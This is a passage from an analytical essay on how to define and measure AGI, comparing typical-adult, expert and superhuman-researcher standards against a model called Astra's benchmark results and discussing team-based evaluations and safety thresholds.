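| Median skilled adult (Levels of AGI) | Unknown | No published comparison across most kinds of task |
| Any skill, learned as efficiently as a human (ARC Prize) | Only on one set of games | Fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels |
| 90th-percentile professional in every non-physical job (Forecasting Research Institute) | Almost certainly not | One job in which it falls short is enough |

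Legg's forecast comes from 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese report on his interview with the Financial Times. He also thinks Astra falls short of OpenAI's definition, which the report gives as the ability to do most economically valuable cognitive work. If he is right about that, Astra also can't be better than the top tenth of professionals in every desk job.

*Humanity's First Exam* offers some independent support for Legg's view that current systems fail on ordinary tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, still made occasional mistakes on its simple questions, such as counting mugs in a picture. Under Legg's rule, failing one task that people typically get right would be enough to disqualify a system. But the exam was built around known AI mistakes, and it didn't establish that people would be right every time.

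Astra does best on ARC Prize's standard, though even there the verdict depends on how one measures efficiency. Before the launch of ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected that AI would need many more actions than people to work out an unfamiliar game, but with OpenAI's software Astra needed fewer. People probably use far less energy, however. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a player's brain uses per game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity, whereas Astra's best run cost about $342 per game. The $342 is the price of running the model, which covers more than electricity, so the difference in energy must be smaller than these figures suggest.

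ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with its standard software. Astra scored only 62.7% with that software. Even a perfect score on such a narrow range of games wouldn't show that Astra can learn every skill a human can.

Low reliability weakens the comparison between AI and skilled workers. 虎嗅网's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that Astra can work independently on tasks of up to about 12 hours with a 50% success rate, but only up to 70 minutes with an 80% success rate. Few employers would keep a professional who failed half of their day-long assignments. The article also says Astra discards the shorthand it invents for a game when the game ends. This may be a sign of the weak long-term memory for which GPT-5 scored zero, but it isn't a test of memory.

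The same article argues that the dispute over Astra proves that AGI hasn't arrived, since a real arrival would end the dispute. This doesn't follow, because people who define AGI differently could still disagree about a much more capable system, just as people with different ideas of "tall" could disagree about someone whose height they had measured.

### Should general intelligence mean typical or expert ability?

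Legg argues for the typical person mainly on the grounds that people have general intelligence. A definition that requires things most people can't do describes something else, such as expertise or genius. The survey's 90th-percentile standard would exclude every person who has ever lived. "General intelligence" is an odd name for what that standard describes, though it may be a sensible definition of an AI that could transform the economy.

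Legg's own test would exclude nearly everyone too, if researchers applied it literally. Suppose it contains 1,000 tasks, and 99% of people can do each one. The average person would still fail ten. A team with two months to study one person would surely find an ordinary task they couldn't do, such as reading a map or remembering faces. A fairer rule would allow an AI to fail as many tasks as a typical person does.

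One reason to hold machines to a stricter standard, though, is that all copies of a model may fail at the same task. When an employee can't do something, a colleague usually can, because people fail at different things.

The case for an expert standard is that some highly consequential abilities are beyond a typical adult. An AI that only matched a typical adult couldn't design a new virus or discover a better way to train AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) therefore base their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on a much more specialised threshold, the "superhuman AI researcher". This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely only on AIs for its research than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to reach this threshold in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

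An AI could pass that threshold and still fail Legg's test because it sometimes miscounts mugs. People could then correctly say that it isn't AGI yet by the typical-person standard, but that would be no reason to feel safe. Legg accepts that the two standards measure different things. He doesn't think minimal AGI would necessarily revolutionise the world, since the typical person won't invent the successor to quantum theory.

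He may be understating the effects on work. People of ordinary ability do most jobs, after some training. An AI that could learn those jobs as well as they do, at a lower price, could affect employment enormously without matching a genius. An ordinary adult trained for the job is a better comparison here than the typical adult or the top professional. Most adults can't process an insurance claim today, but most could probably learn to. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) proposes a test that comes closer to this comparison. A judge would set several days of work on a computer, which could include a period of training, and compare the AI with a skilled professional. Replacing the professional with an ordinary adult who had just had the same training would show whether the AI could take over an ordinary job.

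The choice of standard also explains much of the disagreement about dates. Legg gives minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expects full AGI three to six years after that, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. The median expert in the June survey gave 2050 for AI that outperforms top professionals in every non-physical occupation, and the question also required more than half of the survey's panel to agree that AGI existed. Lifland and colleagues' forecast of 2027 is for a single occupation, so the three forecasts don't contradict one another.

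### AI above the "average human" since 2022

Another approach is to place several levels of human ability on one scale and see when AI passed each one. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* does this with a method from Google DeepMind and the research group Epoch AI. The method uses many models' scores on many benchmarks to estimate how capable each model is and how difficult each benchmark is, much as item response theory does with people and questions. The Policy Lab added groups of people to the data as if they were extra models.

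| Group | Position on the scale | When the best AI passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist, educated in another field | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Expert in the field | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Committee of experts | 2.97 | Not by the time of the analysis |
| Top performer | 4.53 | October 2027 (forecast) |

The most capable model in the data was GPT-5, at 2.81. The forecast for top performers assumes that progress continues in a straight line.

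The "average human" scores in this table come mostly from online workers. One score is 34.5% on MMLU, a 57-subject exam where guessing would give 25%. Another is 88.4% on school science questions, from workers who had at least a high-school education and had passed a practice round. The Policy Lab lists a third score, on trivia questions, but also lists that benchmark among those it removed, so the average human's position depends on two or three numbers. The skilled generalists' position depends partly on one doctoral student's score of 40% on competition mathematics.

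The Policy Lab removed eight of the 38 benchmarks, including ARC-AGI and several tests of common sense, because they were easy for people and hard for AI. When it put them back, the average human ranked above the experts. This absurd result arose because ordinary people had taken the tests that were hard for AI, while experts had mostly taken difficult science exams. The Policy Lab tried filling in the missing scores by assuming that experts would score 100% wherever average people scored above 90%. Most of the expert groups then moved back above the average human, which suggests that missing data caused the problem.

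Removing those benchmarks puts the human groups in a sensible order, but it also removes the tasks on which people had the biggest advantage over AI. The 2022 date therefore applies only to technical and scientific questions, as the Policy Lab states in its summary. It can't be the date when AI overtook the average person in general. By Legg's standard, which requires AI to succeed at the easy things too, AI had not done so by September 2026.

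One reader objected that the claims clearly weren't true in some sense, because average people, generalists and experts were all still employable. The Policy Lab replied that experts had taken these tests and done worse than the leading models, and that it had never claimed the models could replace them. Both points are fair, because the tests consist of well-defined questions, while a job also involves unclear instructions, other people and work that continues for months.

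Employment is also a poor measure of ability. A person may keep a job that an AI could do better, because the law requires a human signature, customers prefer a person, or the employer hasn't yet reorganised the work. An AI may also take a job that it does worse than a person, if it is cheap enough. Average people still had jobs, so AI hadn't replaced them, but their employment doesn't show how many of their tasks AI could do.

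### Testing people and AI as a team

Some researchers think it is a mistake to pit AI against people. Haupt and Brynjolfsson, in *Position*, a 2025 conference paper, call for more "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks together. They argue that benchmarks influence what developers build, so rewarding AI for improving a person's work, rather than for beating a person who works alone, would lead developers to aim to help people instead of replacing them. Team tests can also measure qualities that matter only when a person is involved, such as whether people can understand the AI's explanations.

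Suppose that, working alone, a person scores 60, system A scores 85 and system B scores 80. When the person works with A, they accept its answers without being able to check them, and the team scores 85. B marks its low-confidence answers, so the person catches some of its mistakes and the team scores 91. An ordinary benchmark would rank A first, but someone who wanted an assistant should choose B. To measure how much each system helps, researchers could randomly assign programmers to fix real software faults alone or with one of the two systems, and also test each system alone on the same faults.

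Team tests are slower and more expensive than standard benchmarks, and researchers still have to choose which people to test. A novice may gain a great deal from an AI that only slows an expert down, and people who are used to working with AI will get more out of it. Results from software engineers in California might apply poorly to office workers in Nairobi.

Governments and companies also need to know when a system has become dangerous enough to require extra precautions. A team test, which measures how much an AI improves its human partner's performance, suits dangers such as an AI helping an amateur make a weapon. It can't measure the danger from an AI agent that breaks into a computer network by itself, because the agent has no human partner. Safety rules therefore need thresholds both for what a system can do alone and for what it can help people do.

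AGI has not worked well as such a threshold. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft once contained terms that depended on reaching AGI, but the companies later replaced them with fixed dates, 虎嗅网 reports. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that Brockman now calls AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". OpenAI's "critical" level for cybersecurity is more specific. Fried describes a model at this level as one that can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. This threshold doesn't mention an average person, an expert or any other human group. When OpenAI concluded that Astra might reach it, the company delayed the model's release for more safety testing without first having to settle whether Astra was an AGI.
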